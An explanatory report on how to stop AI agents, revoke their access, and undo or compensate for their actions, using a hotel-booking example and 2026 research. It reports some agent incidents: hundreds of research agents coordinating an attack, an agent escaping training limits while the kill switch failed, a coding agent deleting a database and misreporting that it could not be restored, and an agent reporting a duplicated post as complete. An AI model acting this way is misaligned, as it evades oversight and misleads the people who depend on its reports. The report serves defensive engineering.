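*Revocation* means withdrawing the credentials or permissions an agent acts with. If the agent has its own token, the issuer can cancel that token while the user stays logged in, which can be much more precise than ending the session. The OAuth standard includes a way to request this. An agent that clicks through the hotel's site in the guest's session has no separate token to cancel.

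Stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials leaves a gap, because somebody can restart it with the same identity and permissions. For agents on its own cloud, AWS recommends an automatic procedure:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations as evidence.
2. Attach a rule to the agent's identity that denies every request. This keeps the identity available for the investigation.
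3. Notify any workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe alternative.

AWS also recommends requiring more than one person to approve putting the agent back into service. Saving evidence first preserves records that would otherwise disappear, but the agent can keep acting in the meantime. If it is about to cancel a hotel room, it would be better to block the cancellation first. The rule in the second step only covers services that check it, so it can't stop a request that has already reached a hotel outside AWS.

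An issuer can give an agent tokens that expire after a few minutes unless the issuer renews them. If a stop command never arrives, the issuer can still end the agent's access by not renewing the token. However, a network fault that prevents renewal can also interrupt a legitimate task.

### Why delegated and queued work continues

Suppose the hotel offers tools that agents can use with their own tokens. At 10:01, an agent asks a second agent to reserve a parking space and puts a job in a queue to cancel the old room at midnight. At 10:03, the user revokes the first agent's token. The second agent has its own token, so it continues with the reservation. The queue checked the first token when it accepted the job and doesn't check again, so the hotel still cancels the room at midnight.

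In the main example of *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent's side receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the original token and sees that the local process has ended. All three observations are correct, but another company's queue has already accepted a message that can still take effect.

They propose two measures, called a cut and a fence. The cut permanently retires an authorisation, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. The fence works like the one in Khan's gate, but refuses actions that depend on the retired authorisation.

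Zhu and Wang tested three combinations on a local system. In each case, a worker process started an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the effect.

| Measures | Late effects that went through |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 0 of 2 |

The cut alone failed because the action needed no new permission. The fence also blocked a late effect after a restart, and another from a process that was still using an outdated record of permissions. These few cases demonstrate the mechanism, but they don't show how often late effects occur, and none involved real websites or services. Zhu and Wang argue that token revocation, by definition, leaves the same gap, but they didn't test this.

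Revoking everything connected to an agent can stop work that is still authorised. If two guests use the same booking assistant and one withdraws permission, the assistant should stop working for that guest but continue for the other. It also must not finish the first guest's booking under the second guest's permission. Zhu and Wang therefore record which authorisations each piece of work depends on. Work that depended on a revoked authorisation can continue only if another valid authorisation is sufficient on its own and the system explicitly switches the work to it.

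The system then reports one of three results. It confirms the stop only when every listed service has installed its fence and accounted for the effects it accepted earlier. If it finds work that can still have an effect, it reports that the stop is incomplete. If evidence is missing, it reports "indeterminate", and the passage of time alone cannot change that result to a confirmed stop.

For an ordinary hotel site, the result would probably be "indeterminate", because the site has no fence that the agent's provider could activate and no way to confirm that nothing is pending.

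### Stopping many agents at once

Operators may have to stop agents that influence each other. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as research systems with reduced safeguards, so the scale is weak evidence about shopping agents.

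According to Zhan and colleagues, monitoring flagged the agents' activity, but the significance of that activity wasn't apparent and the run continued. Stopping one agent then would have left more than a thousand running, and even halting all the experiments later didn't affect agents that started afterwards.

A stop that covers every agent also interrupts useful work. Proposed US laws would require developers to be able to shut down a whole model, and doing so would cause the same problem. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, recommends a more selective approach. He advises companies to list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's workload its own identity, so that an administrator can revoke access where necessary.

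Airlock records what each agent has read, which helps identify the agents that have acted on a faulty result. Identity alone doesn't reveal this. Agents under Airlock hold no passwords or device credentials. They send every message and external action through a local program, which can pause an agent or withdraw a single permission.

In one experiment, a smart-home service received a corrupted schedule, and the alert came 15 seconds after its assistant had started work. By then, 15 of 81 tasks had typically used the faulty data and seven wrong commands had reached a lamp. Another 13 wrong commands followed, the first about eight seconds later. Emptying the queue when an alert came wouldn't have prevented most of the agents' later faulty actions, because those actions didn't exist yet.

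Zhan and colleagues compared several ways of stopping the spread in 54 runs of multi-agent workflows:

| What the operator stops | Runs without a faulty effect after the alert | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent's output | 3 | 100% |
| The faulty agent's future messages | 12 | 100% |
| The faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| All protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| All later tasks in the plan | 54 | 38% |
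| Everything that used the faulty data (Airlock) | 54 | 83% |
| Selected actions (Airlock) | 54 | 100% |

As with the controls in A2A and LangGraph, the narrow stops let faulty effects through and the broad ones stopped healthy tasks. Airlock can either pause everything that has used the faulty data or block selected actions. The two methods performed similarly when the fault spread slowly. When affected agents kept starting new tasks, pausing preserved only 54% of the unaffected work, while blocking preserved all of it.

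In the smart-home runs with language models and real lamps, the home's assistant still answered five of six questions correctly when Airlock blocked only selected actions. It answered none when Airlock paused everything affected by a fault in the central plan.

The researchers supplied a correct alert in these comparisons, so they tested containment separately from the harder problem of noticing the fault. The experiments also involved lamps, announcements and test workflows, not websites. To get the same protection, an operator of web agents would have to send every booking and message through Airlock's local programs. The hotel couldn't do this itself, because it sees only the requests that reach its own site.

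### Stand-down drills

A *stand-down drill* is a test in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access systems. Homeland Security Newswire recommends giving agents no system access until they pass, and testing them while they work together. Testing agents separately could miss the kind of cooperation that METR found.

*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky) describes a drill for internet providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, then withdraws permission halfway through. Rather than relying on the provider's dashboard alone, somebody independently checks whether the queued work stopped, the credentials stopped working, delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

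A drill also needs a time limit. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that people must be able to interrupt an AI system within the time its task requires. In the hotel example, the agent was about to cancel the old booking, so the user had only seconds to stop it.

OpenAI took much longer to stop an agent that exceeded its limits during training on 20 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that its safety case had relied on monitoring to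 detect successful attempts to reach the internet. Monitoring detected this one, but nothing stopped the agent promptly. A useful drill should therefore include a run with the automatic stop switched off, so that staff have to end the task themselves.

To test whether revoking a booking agent's access stops its bookings, a developer could use a test hotel with one booking in progress, one queued and one delegated to a second agent. The developer would revoke the first agent's access, try to start a new run with the old credentials, and wait until the queued booking was due. The test hotel's own list would show whether any booking had arrived after the stop.

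## Which actions can be undone

After the user pressed Stop in the hotel example, the old booking and two new ones were all still active. Before repairing such a situation, the user needs to know which effects they can reverse and how much money or effort that would take. Knowing this before the agent acts is even more useful, because the harness can then let harmless steps through and hold irreversible ones.

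### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for returning something exactly to its earlier state:

- Somebody saved the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever undoes the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

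Exact restoration requires all three conditions. For example, a log may contain a customer's old delivery address, but having that record doesn't give anyone permission to change the address back. If exact restoration fails, *compensation* may still be possible. This is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets the effect without erasing it.

The table applies the conditions to common actions on websites. The entries are typical cases, and individual sites differ.

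| Action | Saved earlier state | User can write it back alone | No outsider involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Only if the site or browser keeps a copy | Yes | Yes | Restorable if a copy exists |
| Adding an item to a basket | Yes | Yes | Usually | Restorable |
| Booking a room with free cancellation | Yes | Yes, by cancelling | No, the hotel has the booking | Compensable |
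| Publishing a post | Yes | Yes, by deleting it | Not once somebody has read it | Irreversible once read |
| Sending a message | Yes | Rarely | No | Irreversible, though a correction may help |
| Deleting an account | Perhaps in the company's backup | No | Perhaps | Hard to recover or irreversible |

A draft lost by closing a tab may be recoverable on one site but not on another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a test form in three browsers, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored unsaved plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. No browser recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting. When the page had stored a plain-text draft in the browser after every change, all three recovered it exactly. They tried only two drafts per setup and operated the browsers in different ways, so the results don't show which browser is safer.

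Saving the earlier state on the agent's side helps undo only changes to things that side controls. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before every destructive action, but acknowledges that a snapshot can't take back a sent email, a published message or a request to another company's service.

Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message meant for an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. The right label depends on the mistake, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a private address. A harness that can't distinguish these cases should label the message irreversible.

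An agent is a poor source on whether an action can be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's database and then told him it couldn't be restored. Replit's checkpoints did restore it, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* An agent would do more damage by wrongly saying that an action can be undone, for example by promising a refund that the site doesn't offer.

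### How the answer changes with time

Some actions can be fully undone only until a deadline. Suppose the hotel lets guests cancel the 14 May stay for free until 18:00 on 12 May and keeps the full €240 after that. A user who notices the duplicate booking on 11 May can cancel it for free, but by 13 May the same mistake costs €240. Similarly, a site may keep a deleted account for 30 days, and there may be only a few seconds to delete a public post before someone reads it.

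A label such as "compensable" is therefore incomplete without an expiry time. The harness should read the cancellation deadline from the booking page and save it in the action record with the hotel's time zone. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has an optional field for such a time window.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, include the condition in a calculation. Their software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1:

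- An exact inverse scores *w*, the developer's confidence in the undo rule.
- An inverse that works only under a stated condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for what the user doesn't get back.
- An irreversible effect scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the lowest score, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. With *w* = 1, a booking that the guest can still cancel free of charge scores 1 and is allowed. If cancelling would cost a fee that the developer has rated as a loss of 0.3, the booking scores 0.7 and POLAR blocks it. But because POLAR checks the condition before the action, it would approve a booking at 17:50 on 12 May, even though free cancellation ends ten minutes later.

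An agent that refuses every action that can't be undone can complete fewer tasks. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. For the airline, four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher with POLAR than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest models scored lower. For the shop, five of the six scored lower. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many harmful actions POLAR prevented.

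A delayed undo can also go wrong because other people keep working in the meantime. *Reflections on Undo*, an older theoretical paper, raises this problem for shared objects. Waghmare and Sufi tested eight cases in which a second person edited a file after the agent did, and restoring a saved copy erased the second person's work in all of them.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better model or planner can't resolve the conflict when an irreversible action goes against the user's new wish. Changing the tools helps, as does ordering the steps so that irreversible ones come last. The hotel agent's plan used this order, booking the new room before cancelling the old one.

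### The five reversibility classes

A *reversibility class* is a label for whether and how someone can undo an action's effect or compensate for it. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes. The website examples in the table illustrate their definitions.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a list of rooms | Act |
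| R1, restorable | The three conditions for restoration hold | Editing a draft with saved versions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Booking a room with free cancellation | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Cancelling a room that only hotel staff can reinstate | Ask every time |
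| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a private address to a stranger | Never act without approval |

An action with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them. Waghmare and Sufi ignore notifications that are incidental to the change, so a booking isn't classed as R4 just because it tells the hotel the guest's name. They admit that clearer guidance is needed on how to tell incidental from intended disclosure.

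Each tool has a base class, set by the worst it can do, and narrower rules can lower the class for particular inputs. If an input is missing or matches no rule, the base class applies. An unknown tool is R4 unless it has trusted labels that justify a lower class. An operator can lower a class by recording a reason, except for actions that disclose information. Lowering a class to R1 because of a backup also requires confirming that the backup exists before the action is taken.

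The software that applies the classes uses a simpler rule than the table. By default, it asks the user before R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the harness's existing permissions. In the hotel task, it would ask before each booking and before the cancellation.

It also accounts for what the agent did earlier in the session. Once the agent has read any data, every action that could send data elsewhere becomes R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This *session guard* matters because an agent can leak private data just by opening a web page, for example by putting the data in the page's address.

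### How the classes compare with MCP's hints

Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Under this draft classification, more than half of the tools that change anything are R4.

MCP has its own labels, the hints that its specification warns against trusting. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), there are four, each answering a yes-or-no question:

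- Does the tool only read?
- If it changes something, can it destroy something as well as add to it?
- Can an agent safely repeat the call with the same inputs?
- Does the tool reach outside systems?

If a developer leaves out a hint, the agent's software should assume the worst case for it. No hint covers whether an action can be undone, who is allowed to undo it, what undoing it costs or when the option expires.

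To compare the two systems, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that reach outside systems became R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and non-destructive ones R1. The translated class differed from the draft registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with usable hints, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. The 118 included all 13 comparable R2 tools, because no combination of hints translates to R2. A hotel's booking tool would be classed as R4 whether or not the guest could cancel.

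For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent asks the user. If it followed the hints, the agent wouldn't ask for 20 tools where the registry requires it to, and would ask for 41 where the registry doesn't. These counts aren't error rates for the hints, since the registry's own labels may be wrong. For example, in a separate test, the documented way to undo a commit in Git, a tool for tracking changes to files, didn't fully restore the earlier state during an unfinished merge, although the registry had labelled that action R1.

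*L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that can extend their own abilities, instead computes how easily a tool's actions can be undone from the kinds of effect the tool can have, rather than relying on the tool's own label. A developer may declare a tool's actions harder to undo than the computed label indicates, but the harness won't start if any are declared easier to undo. This prevents developers from overstating how easily actions can be undone only if the list of effects is complete, and a hotel's booking tool may have effects that the harness's developer doesn't know about.

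### What the replay measured

Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. 1,209 runs were harmless and 949 contained an injected attack. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The table shows how often different rules would have required approval.

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions held, of 29 | Successful harmless runs with no request, of 770 |
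|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 | 312 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 | 118 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 1,904 | 29 | 119 |
| The same, but with web reading treated as harmless | 1,891 | 18 | 119 |

The session guard held all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the simple rule for writing, but required nine extra requests. All 11 were in a simulated workplace chat, and the guard held them only because it treats web reading as a possible leak. The result therefore supports watching for leaks through web pages, but provides little evidence on whether the five classes are useful.

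The replay doesn't show that the gate prevented harm. Nobody answered the approval requests, and a user might have approved the attack. A refusal would also have changed the rest of the run, but the recording continued unchanged. The 29 actions are a small selection from 949 attacked runs, and the only model used is old.

Classifying actions prevented almost no interruptions in everyday tasks. In the airline and shop conversations, which were the closest to web bookings, the gate and the simple rule for write actions triggered confirmation requests equally often. About 85% of the harmless runs that had succeeded would have had at least one request, which could contribute to confirmation fatigue. The R2 budget, which would let small compensable purchases go ahead, might reduce this, but it wasn't used in the replay.

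### Why the human review isn't independent

Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. He agreed with only one of the 31 "restorable" ratings in the registry. The differences partly reflect assumptions about who might have seen a change and who would have to do the recovery.

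The 51% match rate is a poor measure of the registry's accuracy. An AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, at least one of them wrong, and Sufi approved them in batches. AI had also helped to draft the registry, so the two sets of labels may share mistakes. The sample included all the R1 and R2 tools, which are rare in the registry, so even a reliable reviewer's match rate wouldn't apply to all 536 tools. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim independent agreement, which would require several people to rate the tools separately without seeing suggestions.

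The software also passed all 738 checks of whether it follows its rules. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks could not test whether the rules are right.

### How TaskVM shows what can't be undone

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, an interface for supervising agents that click through applications, which uses only three categories. An action is *reversible* if ordinary clicks can undo it completely, such as unticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted. It is *compensatable* if another action can offset it, and *irreversible* if neither is possible, as with a completed payment. TaskVM has no category like R3 for actions that only another person can undo, although the user in the hotel example would need to know whether to phone the hotel.

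TaskVM's main contribution is its user interface. Before a rollback starts, a preview lists the steps TaskVM would reverse and marks effects it can't compensate for automatically. It also locks irreversible items and displays a badge explaining why. For the hotel task, a preview could show that the user can cancel both new rooms for free until 12 May, but that a cancelled old room might no longer be available.

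TaskVM plans a rollback solely from its history of completed actions, so the preview omits any action missing from that history. If the history left out the first hotel submission because its outcome was unknown, the preview would show one new room instead of two.

In a study with 37 participants, 11 used TaskVM's rollback a total of 17 times, while two rolled back a total of four times with a comparison chat interface. Participants also rated their ability to correct and control the agent higher with TaskVM (5.6 out of 7) than with the chat interface (4.6). Both interfaces replayed recorded runs, so the study did not test whether real recovery worked.

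Automated tests, in which agents carried out tasks in simulated applications, were less encouraging. On three tasks involving irreversible actions, neither TaskVM nor two simpler agents met all the requirements. TaskVM succeeded on one of three rollback tasks, and the other agents succeeded on none. The categories were also hard to apply consistently. Yang and colleagues describe a mistaken notification as compensatable, because the agent can send a cancellation message, but in one task in their user study they treat a sent chat message as irreversible.

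### Reversible actions can still do harm

Under all these schemes, undoing an action doesn't reverse what it caused in the meantime. The duplicate hotel booking might block €240 on the user's debit card and cause a rent payment to fail. Cancelling the booking releases the money but doesn't cancel the bank's penalty. TinyFish, a software vendor, gives a similar example in its newsletter, in which a refund returns the buyer's money but not the delivery slot they had planned around.

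Strict definitions resolve part of this objection. If the failed rent payment counts as a consequence of the booking, the booking no longer has a limited, known cost and shouldn't be R2. But the harness has no access to the user's bank balance or plans, so it will often assign the lower class anyway. The number of actions also matters, because a thousand bookings with free cancellation could fill a hotel and make it turn away guests, although each booking on its own is compensable.

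The opposite error, asking for approval that users don't want to give, is more common and less serious. For example, a birthday greeting sent to the right friend can't be undone, but few users would want to approve it first.

Reversibility therefore can't replace a judgement of how much damage an action could do. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this, and Kang and colleagues note that POLAR's score measures neither overall safety nor whether the user authorised the action. A harness should set separate limits on amounts, quantities and permissions, and ask the user before taking an action that exceeds any of them, even if it is easy to undo. The harness also has to allow for the time people take to notice a mistake. The policy suggested for R1, acting first and notifying the user afterwards, is safe only if the user reads the notification while the action can still be undone.

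## Restoring state, compensating and retrying

A reversibility class indicates what kind of recovery is possible, but somebody still has to carry it out. Some agents have an "undo" or "rewind" function, but it typically restores only the agent's own state. If an agent has booked three hotel rooms for a user by mistake, restoring that state doesn't cancel the bookings, because they are in the hotel's database.

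### Memory, files and effects

Restoring an earlier state can mean three different things:

- **Restoring the agent's memory.** The harness returns the model's context (the instruction, the plan and the results so far) to a saved version. It can do this exactly, because it stores the context itself.
- **Restoring the browser or files.** The harness puts back saved copies of files or reopens an earlier page. A reopened page shows what the site contains now, which may differ from what the agent saw the first time.
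- **Repairing effects on a website.** The agent's side can't write to the hotel's database, so it has to ask for a new action, such as a cancellation, which the hotel can refuse.

A checkpoint covers the agent's memory and sometimes its files. If the harness in the hotel example restored a checkpoint from 10:02:00, the hotel would still have all three bookings, but the agent would find a completed booking form and no sign that it had submitted the form.

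### How a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose the harness crashes just after the hotel accepts a booking, and then restarts from a checkpoint saved before the booking. The model's restored context doesn't include the booking, so the model submits the form again. The hotel treats this as a new request and makes a second booking.

*ACRFence* (2026) demonstrates this hazard with payments. It tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B with Claude Code's built-in checkpoints. All 10 trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while 10 trials without a checkpoint produced none. Each further crash can add another duplicate, so a malicious service the agent relies on could deliberately cause crashes.

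The restored agent gave the repeated payment a new reference number. Ordinary software usually resends the same request exactly, so the payment company can recognise the duplicate, but a model rewrites the request, and a new number makes it look like a separate payment. Qwen3-32B is a small model, but a stronger one would have the same problem unless it checked the account first, because its restored context wouldn't mention the payment either.

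Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission. In a second attack, an employee lets an agent obtain an approval, returns the agent to the moment just after it, and tells the agent to do something else. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a study of how agent frameworks save and resume work, calls the first attack "action replay" and the second "authority resurrection".

ACRFence records irreversible effects and checks the record after a restoration. If the agent proposes an action that it has already carried out, the harness *replays* the recorded result without contacting the site again. If the agent proposes something different, the harness treats it as a *fork*, a new branch of the task, which should need its own permission. The record must be stored outside the checkpoint so that it survives the restoration. The harness also needs a rule for what counts as the same action, since a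 strict comparison would treat a repeated payment with a new reference number as a different action.

### Retrying when the outcome is unknown

An agent can make a duplicate booking without any crash, as the hotel's timeout showed. Searching for the booking before retrying doesn't rule this out because, as *RetryBench* points out, an empty search result doesn't prove that the first request failed. An ordinary retry is safe only if the site confirms both that the booking doesn't exist and that the first request can no longer create it.

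In one run in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a careful check failed to prevent a duplicate post. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It checked the five most recent posts, then published again. The first post appeared late, so the announcement went out twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. In another run, the same model sent a Mastodon post with an idempotency key. That request also timed out, but retrying with the same key produced only one post, without any check by the agent. Single runs don't show how often either outcome occurs.

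Khan's gate used such keys on the agent's side to refuse repeated actions. A website can use them to recognise a repeated request and return the original result. For the hotel, this would work as follows:

1. The harness creates a key before the first submission and saves it in the action's start event.
2. It sends the key with the booking form, and the hotel stores the key with the booking.
3. If the page times out, the harness sends the form again with the same key.
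4. The hotel finds the key, makes no new booking and returns the confirmation of the existing one.

The request identifier that helped match the hotel's log to the agent's could also serve as this key if the hotel checked whether it had seen the identifier before.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the action itself:

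*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content of the request, time bucket)

The time bucket is the fixed period, such as an hour, in which the request was made. It lets a user place the same order again next week without the site treating it as a repeat. The hotel agent submitted the form at 10:02:05 and 10:02:41, so one-minute buckets would give both submissions the same key, but 30-second buckets would give them different keys and the hotel would accept both. A change in the content, such as an added comment, would also produce a new key. But a family that wanted two identical rooms within the same minute would get only one. Creating a key once for each intended booking and saving it avoids these problems, as long as the harness can tell a retry from a new booking.

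If a site doesn't accept keys, the same paper recommends retrying only after a check finds that the action hasn't succeeded. It acknowledges that this leaves a small window for duplicates. When booking a hotel room, it's usually better to wait or phone the hotel than to retry.

Never retrying isn't a good policy either, because the guest could end up without a room. *RetryBench* notes that a test that counts only duplicates would give that policy a perfect score. A test that counts only correct results would reward an agent that retried blindly and was lucky. *RetryBench* therefore scores whether the available evidence justified the decision, separately from the outcome.

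### The saga pattern

A database can treat several changes as a single *transaction*, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This works because the database controls all the data involved, but a harness booking a hotel room doesn't have that control.

The *saga* pattern is an old solution from database research. According to *AtomicFaaS* (2026), which describes a cloud platform that handles compensation for developers, a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensation. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

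Suppose the agent had to book the new room, cancel the old one and then reserve a parking space for the new date:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Book the new room | Cancel the new room |
| 2. Cancel the old room | Book the old room again |
| 3. Reserve parking | Cancel the parking |

If the car park is full, step 3 fails. The saga then books the old room again before cancelling the new one, so that the guest is never without a room.

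A saga is weaker than a database transaction because other people can see and act on its effects until the compensation runs, and because some steps have no compensation.

A developer can write the compensation for each step of a fixed workflow in advance, but this is harder for an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for prompting a language model to do some of its recovery work, since the model can invent things there too. A safer design attaches a compensation to each tool and saves the details it needs, such as the booking number, as soon as the action takes effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) likewise makes rollback depend on a list of committed effects and a compensation for each.

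### A recovery procedure for the hotel booking

A saga needs to know which steps succeeded. After a timeout or a late stop, somebody has to find that out first:

1. **Stop new actions.** Add the run to the fence's list of stopped runs, withdraw its credentials where possible, and wait for requests that are already under way.
2. **List the effects.** Use the action records to separate committed effects from unknown ones.
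3. **Query the site about each unknown effect.** If an effect doesn't appear, mark it "not seen yet" and check again later.
4. **Compensate.** Ask the user which outcome they want now, then reverse the unwanted effects. Start with those that no other effect depends on.
5. **Verify.** Load the site's current records and compare them with the outcome the user wants.
6. **Record what remains,** including effects that nobody could reverse, refunds that haven't arrived and outcomes that are still unknown.

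The user in the hotel example still wants to move the stay. Cancelling is free, and each booking counts at its full price.

| Step | What happens | Bookings afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | The fence blocks run 7 before it cancels the old room | Old, 881, 882 | €680 |
| 2. List | The log shows booking 882 and one submission with an unknown outcome | Old, 881, 882 | €440 known, perhaps €240 more |
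| 3. Query | The hotel's list also contains booking 881 | Old, 881, 882 | €680 confirmed |
| 4. Compensate | The user cancels 881, the duplicate | Old, 882 | €440 |
| Finish the move | The user cancels the old room | 882 | €240 |
| 5. Verify | The hotel's list contains only 882 | 882 | €240 |
| 6. Record | A new log entry links 881 to step 12 and notes its cancellation | 882 | €240 |

The user now has the single new booking they originally wanted. Keeping 882 makes sense because the user already has its confirmation. Cancelling the old room is the last step of the original plan, not a compensation. The fence still blocks run 7, so the user has to do this step or start a new run. The cancellation should also come only after somebody has confirmed that 882 exists. If the hotel has reserved money on the user's card for booking 881, the record should include that hold until the bank releases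 it.

If the user had said "forget it, keep my old room", the fourth step would have cancelled both 881 and 882 and left the old booking at €200. The order of those two cancellations wouldn't matter, since neither booking depends on the other. But if the agent had added a parking space to booking 881, it would be best to cancel the parking first, because the hotel might not accept a change to a cancelled booking. The procedure therefore orders cancellations by what depends on what, and not simply by when each action happened.

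The third step relies on the hotel's records because an agent can be wrong about what is recoverable. Replit's coding agent wrongly said that the database it had deleted couldn't be restored, which could have led a customer to give up on data that still existed. An agent's claim that a booking can't be cancelled should also be checked against the hotel's terms or with its staff. For verification, TaskVM by Yang and colleagues uses a separate model that examines new screenshots and doesn't see the acting agent's reasoning. However, a screenshot of the hotel's list of bookings won't show a booking that hasn't appeared there yet.

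With an idempotency key, there would have been no duplicate to repair:

| Moment | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first submission | €200 | €200 |
| After the first submission | €440 | €440 |
| After the second submission | €680 | €440 |
| After cancelling the old room | €480 | €240 |

In the right-hand column, the second submission returns the confirmation of booking 881. If the user had pressed Stop at the same moment as before, only the old room would have been left to cancel. The key prevents duplicates but not other mistakes, so an agent that entered the wrong date would still make one booking for that date.

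### When a compensation fails

A cancellation can time out too, leaving its outcome unknown. If the first request did go through, repeating "cancel booking 881" should have no further effect, but repeating "cancel my booking for 14 May" may also cancel booking 882. Refunds are riskier to repeat because a second request can pay out again, so they need an idempotency key, as payments do.

Other failures are permanent. Suppose the agent had finished its original plan, leaving two new bookings for €480, and the user then wanted the old stay back. Reversing the steps gives:

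1. Book the old room again: €680.
2. Cancel 882: €440.
3. Cancel 881: €200.

If somebody else has taken the old room, software that ignores the failed first step and continues would cancel both new bookings, leaving the guest with no room. The software should instead pause and let the guest choose. The guest might keep 882 and cancel only the duplicate, for a total of €240, or look for a room elsewhere before cancelling either booking.

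A compensating action can succeed but still cost money, as cancelling booking 881 would after the free-cancellation deadline. The record should then list the €240 as a loss. Whether the user can recover it depends on the hotel's terms and the law.

### Changes that other people make in the meantime

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of removing an agent's edit from a text file. One restores a saved copy, which can erase later work, and the other two are more careful. They used four small files for each situation, and within each situation all four gave the same result.

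| Later edit by another person | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Also erases the person's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Also erases the person's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

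The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify who changed what. If the agent and someone else changed the same line, a person has to decide which change to keep.

Undoing an agent's database changes can also delete other people's work. In one test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compared it with the saved state would have reported success. A conditional undo was safer because it restored an old value only if the current value was still the one the agent had written.

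Undoing "the last change" can undo the wrong person's work. When a colleague added a Git commit after the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file survived on disk. All the later changes in these tests happened before recovery began, so the tests don't cover edits made during recovery.

Suppose the guest phones the hotel before the cleanup and asks the staff to give booking 881 to a friend. If the agent then cancels 881 as a duplicate, the friend loses the room. The agent should therefore reload the booking just before cancelling. If the name, date or price has changed, it should ask the user before going ahead. TaskVM similarly marks outside changes as conflicts for the user to resolve. The booking could still change in the short time between the check and the cancellation, unless the hotel's system can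 do both as one operation.

### Tests of agents that go back

Returning to an earlier state can help an agent complete its task when the harness controls everything the agent has changed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the model's context and workspace files together at every step. A stuck agent can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

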